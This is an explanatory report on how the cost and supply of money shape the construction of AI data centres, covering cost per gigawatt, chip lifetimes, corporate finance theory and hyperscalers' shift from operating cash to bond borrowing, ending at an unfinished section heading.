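# How capital markets affect the pace of AI training-compute construction

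## What has to be paid for before a frontier model can be trained?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies train these models by running a vast number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and each round of operations slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The chips sit in data centres, industrial buildings with their own substations and cooling plants, and the largest of these now cost tens of billions of dollars. Companies must spend most of that money before a site earns anything. Some of it comes from the profits of large technology companies, and a growing part comes from private lenders and from capital markets, where companies sell bonds and shares to investors. How willing these investors are to fund data centres, and what return they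 require, can therefore affect how much computing capacity companies build and how soon they finish it.

### Compute stock and training compute

The training compute of a model is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training it. A company's compute stock is all the AI computing capacity that it owns or rents at a given time. Training compute is a quantity, like the litres that a pump has moved, while the compute stock is a capacity, like the size of the pump. A simple product connects them:

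training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second of one chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds of training

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, gives an example using NVIDIA's H100 chip, which can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. A thousand H100s running at 30% of peak speed for two months perform roughly 10²⁴ operations, about as many as it took to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. A hundred thousand would perform roughly 10²⁶ in the same time. A developer with ten thousand would need twenty months to reach that total, and by then its competitors would have newer models.

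A developer can rent up to a few thousand chips from a cloud provider at short notice, but larger blocks are harder to find. In August, NVIDIA's finance chief said on the company's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that every cloud it serves was using its chips fully. That is a seller's account of its own market, but it is consistent with the roughly 30% rise in rental prices that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May. A training run that uses hundreds of thousands of chips depends on capacity that someone decided to build well beforehand.

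The stock of chips also has to be much larger than the final run needs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, each matching the peak speed of one H100 chip. One million would be enough for dozens of simultaneous runs on the scale of OpenAI's 2023 model, GPT-4. But OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve users, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

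### The cost of one gigawatt

The industry measures data centres by their electric power. One gigawatt (GW) is roughly what a million American homes draw. In his Brookings Institution paper *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that a 1 GW AI campus costs about $41 billion. He scales this up from a 200-megawatt (MW) campus costing $8.2 billion, of which $2.2 billion is for the facility, $0.4 billion for additional power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. About 167 of the 200 MW reach the computing equipment, enough for some 1,170 racks of NVIDIA's GB300 generation, and the rest goes to cooling and electrical losses.

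The investment firm Bernstein gives a lower total of $35 billion for 1 GW of data center capacity, with a finer breakdown, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). The main AI chips (GPUs) account for 39% of the total and networking for 13%. Mechanical and electrical systems account for nearly a third, including about 6% for generators and turbines, 5% for transformers and 4% for backup batteries and their electronics. Cooling accounts for about 4%. Bloomberg priced a hypothetical 1 GW site near Abilene, Texas, at about $30 billion, according to Exame's *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026). That includes $17.1 billion for chips and servers, $3 billion for electrical infrastructure, $1.66 billion for cooling and $2.79 billion as a reserve for overruns, which leaves about $5.5 billion for the building and everything else. These breakdowns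 don't list land separately, though the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield found that American sites with power available had gained 51% in value over a year.

| Estimate | Total per GW | Computing equipment | Everything else | The gigawatt refers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Nieuwerburgh, September 2026 | $41bn | $28bn | $13bn | whole site |
| Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), November | $44bn | $30bn | $14bn | servers only |
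| Bernstein, autumn 2025 | $35bn | about $20bn | about $15bn | not specified |
| Bloomberg, October 2026 | $30bn | $17bn | $13bn | not specified |

Much of the disagreement comes from whose power is counted in a gigawatt. It can be that of the chips, the servers, all the computing equipment, or the whole site, each of which draws more than the last. Epoch AI estimates that its $44 billion figure is equivalent to about $30 billion per gigawatt of whole-site power. Van Nieuwerburgh's figure is still about a third higher on the same definition, so the later date and newer chips probably matter too.

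Chip prices have risen steeply with each generation. NVIDIA says its potential revenue per gigawatt rose from about $18 billion with Hopper chips to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin, which it began shipping in August 2026. Memory is one reason for the increase. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that a Vera Rubin rack costs $7.8 million, a quarter of it for memory, compared with about $4 million for a GB300 rack. Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* reports Bernstein's higher figure for the same rack. If a customer bought everything NVIDIA counts in its $40 billion, and everything else cost the $13 billion that Van Nieuwerburgh gives, a gigawatt would cost $53 billion.

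Cost also depends on who makes the chip. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Costs Twice As Much As Google And Amazon's Custom AI* (2026), Morgan Stanley finds that a gigawatt of Blackwell chips costs about twice as much as a gigawatt of Google's or Amazon's own designs, but that NVIDIA's chips deliver two to eight times the computation per watt. Cost per gigawatt is therefore a poor guide to cost per unit of computation.

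Estimates for the building alone differ in scope. Business Standard's *What does it cost to build an AI data centre in India?* cites an index from Turner & Townsend, a construction consultancy, in which the American average is $12.08 million per MW. That figure is for an air-cooled 60 MW design and excludes land, utility works and computing equipment. Cushman & Wakefield's average for new facilities in the United States and Canada is $17.6 million per MW, also without chips. For a whole site with Blackwell-generation chips, about $40 billion per gigawatt is a defensible central figure for 2026, though any figure from $30 billion to $50 billion can be correct, depending on the definition.

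### Asset lives and the price of a training run

A data center's building and power connection outlast several generations of chips. NVIDIA has secured land, power and buildings for OpenAI's use at a campus in Portsmouth, Ohio, and expects the campus to go through multiple chip upgrades over 20 years. If chips last five years and prices stay constant, the owner of the one-gigawatt data center in Van Nieuwerburgh's example would spend $13 billion on the site once and a total of $112 billion on four rounds of computing equipment over 20 years.

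To compare assets with different lives, analysts convert each purchase price into an equal yearly charge. They multiply the price by a capital recovery factor:

factor = r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Here n is the life of the asset in years and r is the cost of capital, the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require. Epoch AI uses a factor of 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for facilities, so $1 billion of servers costs $240 million a year and $1 billion of facilities costs $130 million. In its model, a site with 1 GW of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year, including running costs. Electricity accounts for only about $0.6 billion of that, calculated from the model's inputs. The life of the chips matters far more, because the yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if they last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven.

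How long AI chips stay profitable to run is disputed. NVIDIA claims that Vera Rubin delivers 30 times the output per megawatt of the previous generation, which would give an owner short of power good reason to replace old chips well before they fail. Yet Anthropic agreed this year to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI built around H100s, and part of its successor. Old chips keep earning money while computing capacity is scarce, but a glut would make that much harder.

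The yearly figures can also be used to estimate roughly what one training run costs. Developers disclose little about their recent models, so the estimate has to start from the cost of the hardware. In Epoch AI's model, a full gigawatt of capacity costs its owner about $1.4 billion for two months. Renting costs more. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, while its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 GW. At the midpoint of that range, it spent about $13 billion per gigawatt per year, or a little over $2 billion for two months. A two-month run on 100,000 H100-equivalents, about a ninth of a gigawatt in OpenAI's 2025 fleet, would therefore cost about $150 million on owned hardware or $230 million on rented hardware.

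If half of OpenAI's $16 billion budget went to research and development, and most of that to experiments as in 2024, then all its final runs of 2025 together cost less than $4 billion. A single frontier run that year probably cost between $150 million and $2 billion in compute. OpenAI's plan to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026 leaves room for more expensive runs. The site has to exist before a run can start, and even a $2 billion run costs only a twentieth as much as the site, because it uses only two months of machines that last for years.

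### From land option to first revenue

Contracts vary, but the payments for a new site usually fall in this order:

1. The site developer pays for an option, which reserves the land without buying it, and pays the utility to study a grid connection. These sums are small beside the rest.
2. It puts down deposits on equipment with long delivery times, such as transformers and turbines, often before it has every permit.
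3. It buys the land and pays contractors in instalments as the work proceeds.
4. The company that will own the chips orders them and pays around delivery, which is the largest bill of all. NVIDIA has given some highly rated customers longer to pay for large orders.
5. Technicians install and test the machines. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, put this at about three months in May 2025 and at weeks by the end of that year.
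6. The customer starts to pay rent, or the owner starts to use the capacity itself.

The backers of a $41 billion site that takes two years to build and opens all at once would spend $13 billion on land, building and power, then $28 billion on computing equipment in the last few months, before receiving any income. At the $13 billion a year that OpenAI seems to have paid per gigawatt, rent would take more than three years to cover this spending, not counting running costs. The backers would therefore recover their money more than five years after work began, when the first chips may be near the end of their useful lives.

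Opening in stages narrows the gap. If a quarter of the site opens every six months, the first three parts bring in about $10 billion before the last one opens, and the unrecovered sum peaks near $31 billion. Large sites usually open this way, but somebody must still fund most of the cost for years. For a young company, that sum can be much larger than its income. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, it had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue, according to Epoch AI.

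### Who supplies the money and who owns the chips

The hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle), can pay for much of their construction with cash from their own operations. The usual measure of this ability is free cash flow, which is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital expenditure (capex), the money it spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the five companies' capex above $400 billion in 2025 and projects more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time.

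A company that needs more money than its operations bring in can raise debt or equity. It must repay debt with interest, and a bond is debt that investors can trade. Equity is a share of ownership. Shareholders expect a higher return than lenders because they have no promise of repayment and get only what remains after lenders are paid. In August 2026, Mint quoted Mohit Mittal of the bond manager PIMCO, who would want at least 10% a year from shares if bonds paid 7%.

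Lenders judge a borrower's risk partly by its credit rating, which agencies such as Moody's assign. Investment-grade borrowers are unlikely to default, while riskier, high-yield borrowers pay more interest. The spread is a bond's extra yield over a government bond of the same maturity, often measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Hyperscaler bonds due in 2035 yielded 5.7% on average in Mint's August figures, a spread of 105 basis points over the ten-year US Treasury bond, up from 44 a year earlier. A credit default swap insures a lender against default, so its price also reflects the borrower's risk. Five-year cover on Oracle cost 2.13% of the insured sum per year, about five times the price a year earlier. At that rate, a lender would have paid $213,000 a year to insure $10 million of Oracle bonds.

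AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their machines from hyperscalers or neoclouds. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are younger and more indebted companies that rent out AI chips. NVIDIA, the dominant chip maker, also invests in its customers and supports some of their borrowing. Site developers secure land and power and put up the buildings, using equity from infrastructure funds, property companies and private equity firms. Banks often lend during construction. Bond funds buy the bonds of large companies, and insurers buy long-dated debt to match what they will owe their policyholders. Private lenders such as Apollo and Blackstone negotiate loans directly with borrowers, sometimes through a separate company that owns a single site. All of them have to account for the chips' short lives. *Where Are They Now?* (2026), in the property investors' magazine PREA Quarterly, identifies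 chips that lose value faster than their leases run out as a continuing weakness of data-centre finance.

Ownership of the chips is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate is a loose measure of ownership because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company, and some of the capacity it assigns to a technology company may belong partly to outside investors or be collateral for loans.

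OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware, but Epoch AI tentatively estimates that they used 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) together probably used less than half. The rest ran workloads such as recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and other cloud customers' jobs, and revenue from these uses helps pay for the same data centres.

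## Why would the cost or supply of money change how fast compute is built?

The backers of a large data centre pay most of its cost years before rent can cover it, so more expensive or scarcer money could slow construction. Corporate finance theory starts from a benchmark case in which the source of the money makes no difference. Each assumption in that case that fails for data centres gives a separate reason why finance might affect the pace of building.

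### When the source of money makes no difference

Modigliani and Miller (1958), in *The Cost of Capital, Corporation Finance and the Theory of Investment*, asked what return a company must earn on a project when it can pay for it with either debt or equity. They assumed that investors trade shares and bonds in perfect markets, agree on the return to expect from each company's assets and, at first, regard all debt as safe. They then showed that a company's total market value depends only on what its assets earn:

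V = D + S = X / ρ

Here D is the market value of the company's debt, S is the value of its shares, X is its expected yearly profit before interest, and ρ is the return that investors require from equally risky businesses.

The proof uses arbitrage between two companies with identical profits, one with debt and one without. If the indebted company were worth more in total, its shareholders could sell their shares, borrow the equivalent sum themselves and buy into the debt-free company. They would get more income for the same money, and their selling would push the two values back together. If the indebted company were worth less, investors could buy a mixture of its shares and bonds and get the debt-free company's income at a discount.

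Lenders accept a lower return than shareholders, so debt looks like the cheap option. But more debt makes the shares riskier, and shareholders ask for more in return:

return on shares = ρ + (ρ − r) × D / S

where r is the interest rate. With ρ at 10%, r at 5%, debt of 4,000 and shares worth 6,000, shareholders require 13.3%, and the extra cost of equity cancels the saving on debt.

A company should therefore build only what returns at least ρ, however it raises the money. Modigliani and Miller give the example of a company that borrows 100 at 4% for a project yielding 8%. If investors require 10% from such businesses, the project adds only 80 to the company's value but 100 to its debts, so the shareholders lose 20. By the same logic, a hyperscaler that can sell bonds at under 6% should still reject a data centre that would return 7% if investors want 10% for that kind of risk.

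This result concerns only the mix of funding and does not determine the level of ρ. If investors became more wary of AI and required a 12% return, fewer sites would be worth building, even in perfect markets.

### Which assumptions fail for data centres

Outside investors know less about a company than its managers do. The managers know how firm its customer contracts are and how far behind schedule its contractors have fallen, while a buyer of its shares has to guess. *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment* (Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen, 1988) draws on earlier work by Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf to explain why this makes outside money expensive. Suppose a data-centre company is truly worth $100 billion, but investors can't tell it from weaker rivals and price it at $80 billion. To raise $20 billion, it must give new shareholders a fifth of the enlarged company. The site it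 builds with that money must be worth at least $25 billion for the existing shareholders to break even. The company would therefore turn down a site that cost $20 billion and was worth $24 billion, even though it would be a good investment.

A company with $20 billion of its own cash would build that site. Companies therefore tend to spend their profits first, then borrow, and sell new shares last. Excluding new share issues, retained earnings supplied 71% of American manufacturers' funds between 1970 and 1984.

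Collateral, the property a lender can seize if the borrower stops paying, is also weaker here than in the benchmark. Modigliani and Miller treat a company's income as endless, but an AI chip earns income for perhaps five years. A borrower who finances 80% of the price of some chips and repays the principal in equal annual installments over five years still owes 48% of the price after two years. Chips that lose value evenly over five years would then be worth 60% of their original price, enough to cover the debt, but a new generation of chips could cut their value to 40%, leaving the lender short. Borrowers are also most likely to default during a glut of computing capacity, when seized chips would fetch least.

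Default itself destroys value. Modigliani and Miller conceded in a footnote that reorganising a failed company costs money and can permanently damage its prospects. The loss is greater when a data centre is half-finished, because it earns nothing and few buyers could complete it. Lenders protect themselves with covenants, which are loan conditions that may limit further borrowing or require the company to hold a minimum amount of cash. As Fazzari and colleagues point out, a company whose income drops can then find new debt harder to get when it needs it most.

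### The price of money as a yearly charge

Financing conditions are how much money a company can raise at a given time, at what price and on what terms. They can slow construction through a price channel, in which investors require a higher return and fewer projects are profitable enough to build. They can also slow it through a quantity channel, in which lenders refuse a loan or limit its size, whatever interest rate the company offers.

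The price channel is weaker for chips than for buildings because chips have shorter lives. The capital recovery factor is the yearly charge, per dollar of purchase price, that covers both the purchase price and the return on capital. If the cost of capital rises from 6% to 9%, the charge on a chip that lasts five years rises from 23.7 to 25.7 cents, or about 8%. For a building that lasts 20 years, it rises from 8.7 to 11.0 cents, or about 26%. The chip's owner has to recover 20 cents a year just to get the purchase price back, so the return on capital is a small part of the charge. The building's owner has to recover only 5 cents a year, so the return is a much larger part.

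The table applies these factors to Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion site, with an assumed 20-year life for whatever the $13 billion not spent on computing equipment buys.

| Case | Computing equipment, per year | Site, per year | Total, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% cost of capital, five-year chips | $6.6bn | $1.1bn | $7.8bn |
| 9% cost of capital, five-year chips | $7.2bn | $1.4bn | $8.6bn |
| 6% cost of capital, four-year chips | $8.1bn | $1.1bn | $9.2bn |

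Raising the interest rate by three percentage points increases the total cost by about 11%. Shortening the chips' useful life by one year increases it by about 18%, so an investor has more reason to worry about new chips making existing ones obsolete early than about higher interest rates.

An 11% rise in cost is small compared with how fast AI companies are expanding. A developer with a fixed yearly budget could afford about 10% less capacity. OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 2.2-fold in the year to mid-2025, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate a 10% shortfall is a delay of about seven weeks. The rise would also change few decisions while customers pay well above cost. At the $13 billion a year that OpenAI seems to have paid per gigawatt, an owner could absorb an extra $0.8 billion. The rise would matter more for sites with doubtful tenants, or if rents fell close to cost. Because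 higher rates add most to the cost of buildings, substations and power plants, a lasting rise in rates could delay these parts of a site, which must be in place before any chip can run.

### When lenders refuse or change the terms

In most markets, a shortage pushes up the price until supply meets demand. Lending can work differently, as Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss showed in 1981. A lender that can't tell safe borrowers from risky ones has to offer them all the same interest rate. When it raises that rate, the safe borrowers drop out, while those gambling on a big win stay. The share of loans that go bad rises, and beyond some point a higher rate earns the lender less. The lender then earns more by keeping the rate down and turning away some applicants, including some who look exactly like those it accepts.

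Modigliani and Miller similarly wrote that high interest can be self-defeating, because the payments could bankrupt the borrower in an ordinary bad year. They expected a company that was finding it harder to borrow to face tighter restrictions, and finally refusal, more than higher rates. Many lenders also limit how much they lend to one borrower or industry, so a sound project can fail to get funding because the lender has reached its limit on AI debt.

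Loan terms can affect how much a company builds even when the loan goes ahead. Suppose a company that rents out chips has $5.6 billion of its own money. If lenders will fund 80% of a chip purchase, it can buy $28 billion of equipment, enough for the one-gigawatt site above. If they will fund only 60%, it can buy $14 billion, half as much, even at the same interest rate. For a fleet growing 2.2-fold a year, losing half its capacity sets it back more than ten months.

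The length of the loan has a similar effect. At 6% interest, the yearly payment on a $22.4 billion loan is $5.3 billion over five years and $8.4 billion over three. A lender worried about the resale value of chips has good reason to ask for the shorter term, but the rent many customers pay wouldn't cover the higher payments. So for chips, access to loans and their terms can matter more than the interest rate.

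Modigliani and Miller thought a real shortage of equity would be a problem only for small or new firms. OpenAI and Anthropic are not small, but they are new, and their building plans are very large relative to their income.

People in the industry worry about both the cost and the supply of money. In *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*, Microsoft engineers St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues (2026) write that investors' capacity for risk may have reached its limit. Unless each dollar of equipment does far more useful work, they expect a higher cost of capital at best and "capital starvation" at worst. This concern motivates their engineering paper, but they give no financial evidence for it.

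### Does investment that follows cash flow prove a constraint?

Economists can't observe what a company would have built if financing had been easier, so they look at how its investment responds to cash flow. If outside money costs no more than the company's own, a change in profits shouldn't affect how much it builds, as long as its opportunities stay the same. If outside money is more expensive or unavailable, investment should rise and fall with cash flow.

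Fazzari and colleagues tested this on 422 American manufacturers between 1970 and 1984. They sorted the firms by dividends, reasoning that a firm short of outside money would keep its profits and invest them. The 49 firms in the lowest-dividend group retained an average of 94% of their income, and their real sales grew 13.7% a year. Another 39 firms paid slightly higher dividends, and the remaining 334 were mostly mature companies that retained 58%. Deviations from trend in investment and cash flow had a correlation of 0.92 in the lowest-dividend group, compared with 0.20 in the group of 334. The difference persisted in regressions that controlled for Tobin's q, the ratio of a firm's market value to the cost of its assets, used as a proxy for the quality of the firm's investment opportunities. Fazzari and colleagues concluded that financing constraints held back the low-dividend firms.

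For *Do Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities Provide Useful Measures of Financing Constraints?* (1997), Kaplan and Zingales read the annual reports of the same 49 firms. They judged that in 85% of firm-years, the firm could have invested more if it had wanted to. One of the firms, Hewlett-Packard, told shareholders in 1982 that relying on its own funds had never limited its growth.

Kaplan and Zingales then compared the 19 firms that never seemed constrained with the 22 that were probably constrained at some point. An extra dollar of cash flow was associated with about 70 cents of extra investment in the first group and 34 cents in the second, the reverse of what the original interpretation predicts. Managers may play down their troubles in annual reports, so Kaplan and Zingales also tried a purely numerical criterion. Among the 13 firms whose earnings always covered their interest at least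 2.5 times, an extra dollar of cash flow was associated with 67 cents of extra investment.

They also gave a theoretical reason. Let W be a firm's own funds and I its investment. The effect of one more dollar of its own funds is:

dI/dW = C″ / (C″ − F″)

C″ measures how quickly the extra cost of outside money rises as the firm raises more of it, and F″, which is negative, measures how quickly the return on further investment declines. The effect is positive for any firm whose outside money gets more expensive as it raises more. Whether the effect is larger for a more constrained firm depends on how these two rates change as the firm raises and invests more, so there is no general rule. The same model implies that a firm invests less as outside money becomes more expensive relative to its own, so Kaplan and Zingales accepted that constraints reduce investment and disputed the measure of those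 constraints.

Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen replied in 2000 with *Investment-cash flow sensitivities are useful*, which argues that this model misrepresents the approach used in the literature and that the classification of firms is flawed, both in which firms count as constrained and in how constrained they are. Still, the annual reports make it hard to treat a close link between cash flow and investment as proof, by itself, of a constraint. Cash flow can also rise because business is good, which is a reason to build. Both sides also rely on a sample that contains only manufacturers with unbroken records over 15 years, so the firms most likely to run out of money would have dropped out of it.

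The hyperscalers' capex has risen to about the level of their operating cash flow. This might mean that a lack of cash is limiting how much they build, or equally that they see enough good opportunities to spend everything they earn on them. Better evidence of a constraint would be a lender withdrawing from a planned site, or a company delaying a building it still wanted because financing terms had changed.

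### The value of waiting and the next funding round

A company may also delay building when money is available. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explained that a firm that can postpone an irreversible project holds something like a financial option, which it gives up by building. The project should therefore earn enough to cover its cost and the value of the lost option.

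Suppose a site costs $41 billion, and within a year its backers will learn whether the income from it is worth $60 billion or $30 billion, with equal odds. Building now gives an expected gain of $4 billion. If they wait, they can build only in the $60 billion case, for a gain of $19 billion. That gain has a 50% chance and comes a year later, so at a 10% discount rate it is worth about $8.6 billion today. They should therefore wait, even though building now would be profitable on average. More uncertainty makes waiting more attractive. If the two possible values were $70 billion and $20 billion, the average would be the same, but waiting would be worth about $13 billion.

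This arithmetic depends on the good case still being available in a year. In the first example, building at once becomes the better choice if a year's delay cuts the value of the good case from $60 billion to below about $50 billion. An AI developer might easily lose that much, because its rivals would train better models in the meantime and take the customers, chips and grid connections. Fear of falling behind can therefore lead companies to build early despite uncertainty that would normally make them wait. Companies usually compromise by building in stages, so that they learn from each stage before paying for the next.

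But staging also creates what Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf call financing risk. A young company can fail because investors have turned cautious by the next round, even if its project is going well. Suppose the $41 billion site needs two equal rounds, and an unfinished site would sell for $10 billion. If the second round fails, the backers lose $10.5 billion. A 28% chance of failure would wipe out the expected gain of $4 billion.

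Fear that a later funding round will fail can be self-fulfilling. If enough early investors expect it to fail, they won't fund the first round, and a project that would have been profitable never starts. Investors could commit all the money at the start, but they would then lose the option to stop if the news is bad. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue that this trade-off especially hurts the most experimental projects, where the option to stop early is most valuable, and that such projects therefore depend on periods when investors are confident. A frontier AI developer fits this description fairly well, since its plans rely on several more funding rounds and nobody knows what its next models will earn.

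### Why one model recommends $25 trillion a year

Epoch AI's economic model GATE, described in the technical paper *GATE* (2025), gives a very different answer about how much to invest. In the model, spending on chips and research increases effective compute, which is computing capacity multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI take over more of the tasks that people do for pay. This raises output, some of which is reinvested in AI. One imaginary planner makes every spending decision for the whole world to maximize people's total consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less.

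*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that, with its model's default settings, the best amount to invest in AI in 2025 was about $25 trillion. That was 24% of world output and roughly 60 times what the five hyperscalers spent on all their long-lived assets that year. The amount is so large because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and an AI that could do all their work would capture much of that value every year. Reaching that point sooner would therefore justify huge spending now.

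GATE does include some friction. Epoch AI gave the model a steep adjustment cost for computing hardware, because producing many chips in a short time makes each additional one more expensive. The formula for ordinary capital in the technical paper shows how such a cost works:

total cost = I + a × I² / (2K)

K is the existing stock, I is the yearly addition to it, and a is a parameter measured in years. If a were one year, doubling the stock in a year would cost 50% more than the plain price.

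Users can also add uncertainty. In one version, the planner sees a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks, and learns the truth as automation proceeds. The planner also undervalues research, as companies do when others benefit from their discoveries. With both changes, the best level of investment falls to about 15% of world output, or about $16 trillion. This lower figure already accounts for much of the case for caution, and it is still far above anything investors have funded.

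GATE leaves out finance. It has no competing companies, interest rates or market prices. Its planner draws on the world's output without borrowing, so the model omits lenders' worries about default, shareholders' objections to selling a stake too cheaply, and the risk that a second funding round fails. The planner also counts every benefit to society, including those a real investor would ignore because it couldn't collect them. In a review published by Epoch AI, Ben Golub adds that the people who control research spending ignore its harms to others as well as its benefits. Those harms include loss of control over weapons and political instability, and counting them could lower the best level of investment.

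Epoch AI itself calls the $25 trillion result dubious, and real investors behave differently. Epoch AI reports that when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, chip makers and investors reacted with disbelief.

Potlogea and Ho don't claim to know why actual investment is so much lower. They mention possible regulation and taxes, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and the possibility that investors can see a flaw in the model. They also consider the model's default forecast of 23% world growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, but still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The result can't show how much of the shortfall comes from finance, because the model's planner never needs a loan and would spend the same amount however much lenders were willing to lend.

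## How do the largest cloud companies fund their data centres?

Until recently, the hyperscalers could build data centres largely without borrowing, as the planner in GATE does. Amazon raised $0.7 billion of long-term debt in the twelve months to June 2025 and $81.9 billion in the next twelve (Amazon, 2026). The US Federal Reserve found the same shift across the hyperscalers, whose strong cash flows had kept their need for debt low until 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

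### From operating cash to borrowing

Amazon's results show the change quarter by quarter. Each row below covers twelve months to smooth out the holiday season, and capex is net of equipment sales and incentives.

| Twelve months to | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow | Capex as share of operating cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $115.9bn | $77.7bn | $38.2bn | 67% |
| March 2025 | $113.9bn | $88.0bn | $25.9bn | 77% |
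| June 2025 | $121.1bn | $103.0bn | $18.2bn | 85% |
| September 2025 | $130.7bn | $115.9bn | $14.8bn | 89% |
| December 2025 | $139.5bn | $128.3bn | $11.2bn | 92% |
| March 2026 | $148.5bn | $147.3bn | $1.2bn | 99% |
| June 2026 | $161.4bn | $169.0bn | −$7.6bn | 105% |
| September 2026 | $168.3bn | $210.7bn | −$42.4bn | 125% |

Between the first and last rows of the table, operating cash flow grew 45%, while capital expenditure grew 171%.

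Amazon spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, up from $35.1 billion a year earlier, according to Exame's *Amazon tem margem recorde e AWS acelera, mas lucro decepciona* (2026). Its operations brought in about $42.4 billion that quarter, about $35 billion less than this spending. The $42.4 billion is the sum of the $35.5 billion that operations brought in during the third quarter of 2025 and the $6.9 billion rise in Amazon's twelve-month operating cash flow between June and September 2026. Amazon (2026) also reported a free cash outflow of $42.4 billion for the full twelve months, but the match is a coincidence.

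Some of Amazon's third-quarter spending may have paid for equipment delivered earlier. In the first half of 2026, the value of equipment that Amazon had received but not yet paid for rose by $20.6 billion, in effect a short-term loan from its suppliers. Third-quarter capex was then about $20 billion above analysts' estimates, according to CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). Amazon has kept its plan to spend $220 billion in 2026, which would leave less than $50 billion for the last quarter. The plan also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

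Hyperscalers also spend some of the money they borrow on things other than data centres. In the first half of 2026, Amazon's capex exceeded its operating cash flow by about $25 billion, and it spent another $39.8 billion on acquisitions, stakes in private companies and similar items. Together these left it almost $65 billion short, and it raised $67 billion of long-term debt. Counting all of a hyperscaler's bonds as data-centre funding therefore overstates how much bondholders contribute.

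Alphabet had $24.6 billion left after capex in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, its capex of $51.4 billion exceeded its operating cash flow of $42.3 billion, leaving free cash flow of −$9.1 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). A $5.2 billion payment for an old European fine accounts for more than half of that shortfall, but the next quarter's shortfall will probably be larger. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet must spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its 2026 capex plan of $195 billion to $205 billion.

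Alphabet could have covered its third-quarter cash shortfall from savings. It ended the quarter with $265.1 billion in cash and marketable securities, yet it raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares, together more than four times the shortfall. The share sale was unusual because companies tend to sell new shares only after turning to other sources of money. Alphabet's managers may have been preparing for 2027, when they expect capex to increase significantly, or they may have thought the shares were well priced. Either way, the negative free cash flow is not evidence that a lack of money is limiting Alphabet's construction. Amazon has less spare cash. In the first nine months of 2026, its cash and equivalents fell from $86.8 billion to $55.8 billion, even though it raised $115.1 billion of long-term debt.

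Meta and Oracle each sold about $25 billion of bonds in 2026, while Microsoft sold none, according to *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026). Matt Brill heads North American investment-grade credit at the asset manager Invesco, whose funds may hold these companies' debt.

Amazon's figures give a rough idea of how much construction depends on outside money. Over the twelve months to September 2026, operating cash flow covered 80% of capex. Without outside money or reserves, Amazon's capex would have been a fifth lower. Capex was growing 82% a year, so this would have set it back about four and a half months. The bigger effect would come later, because capex could then grow only as fast as operating cash flow, which rose 29% over the year.

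### How a company sells a bond

A large, well-known company can usually complete a bond sale within days:

1. The company chooses an amount, a currency and one or more maturities, and hires banks to run the sale.
2. Rating agencies grade the new bonds, mainly on the finances of the whole company.
3. The banks propose a spread over government bonds and collect orders from bond funds, insurers and pension funds.
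4. If orders far exceed the amount on offer, the banks narrow the spread or the company sells more. If orders are thin, it must pay more or sell less.
5. The company and its banks fix the final price and divide the bonds among the buyers, who pay a few days later.
6. The company pays interest until the bonds mature, then repays them, often by selling new ones.

Alphabet's notes are unsecured, so their holders have a claim on the company but no particular data centre as collateral. Alphabet can pay the interest from its advertising and cloud revenue even if one site fails. Its bondholders therefore worry much less about a chip's five-year life than a neocloud's lender does. A hyperscaler can also raise the money before choosing a site, and it doesn't need a lender's approval for each building.

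### What limits the size of a sale

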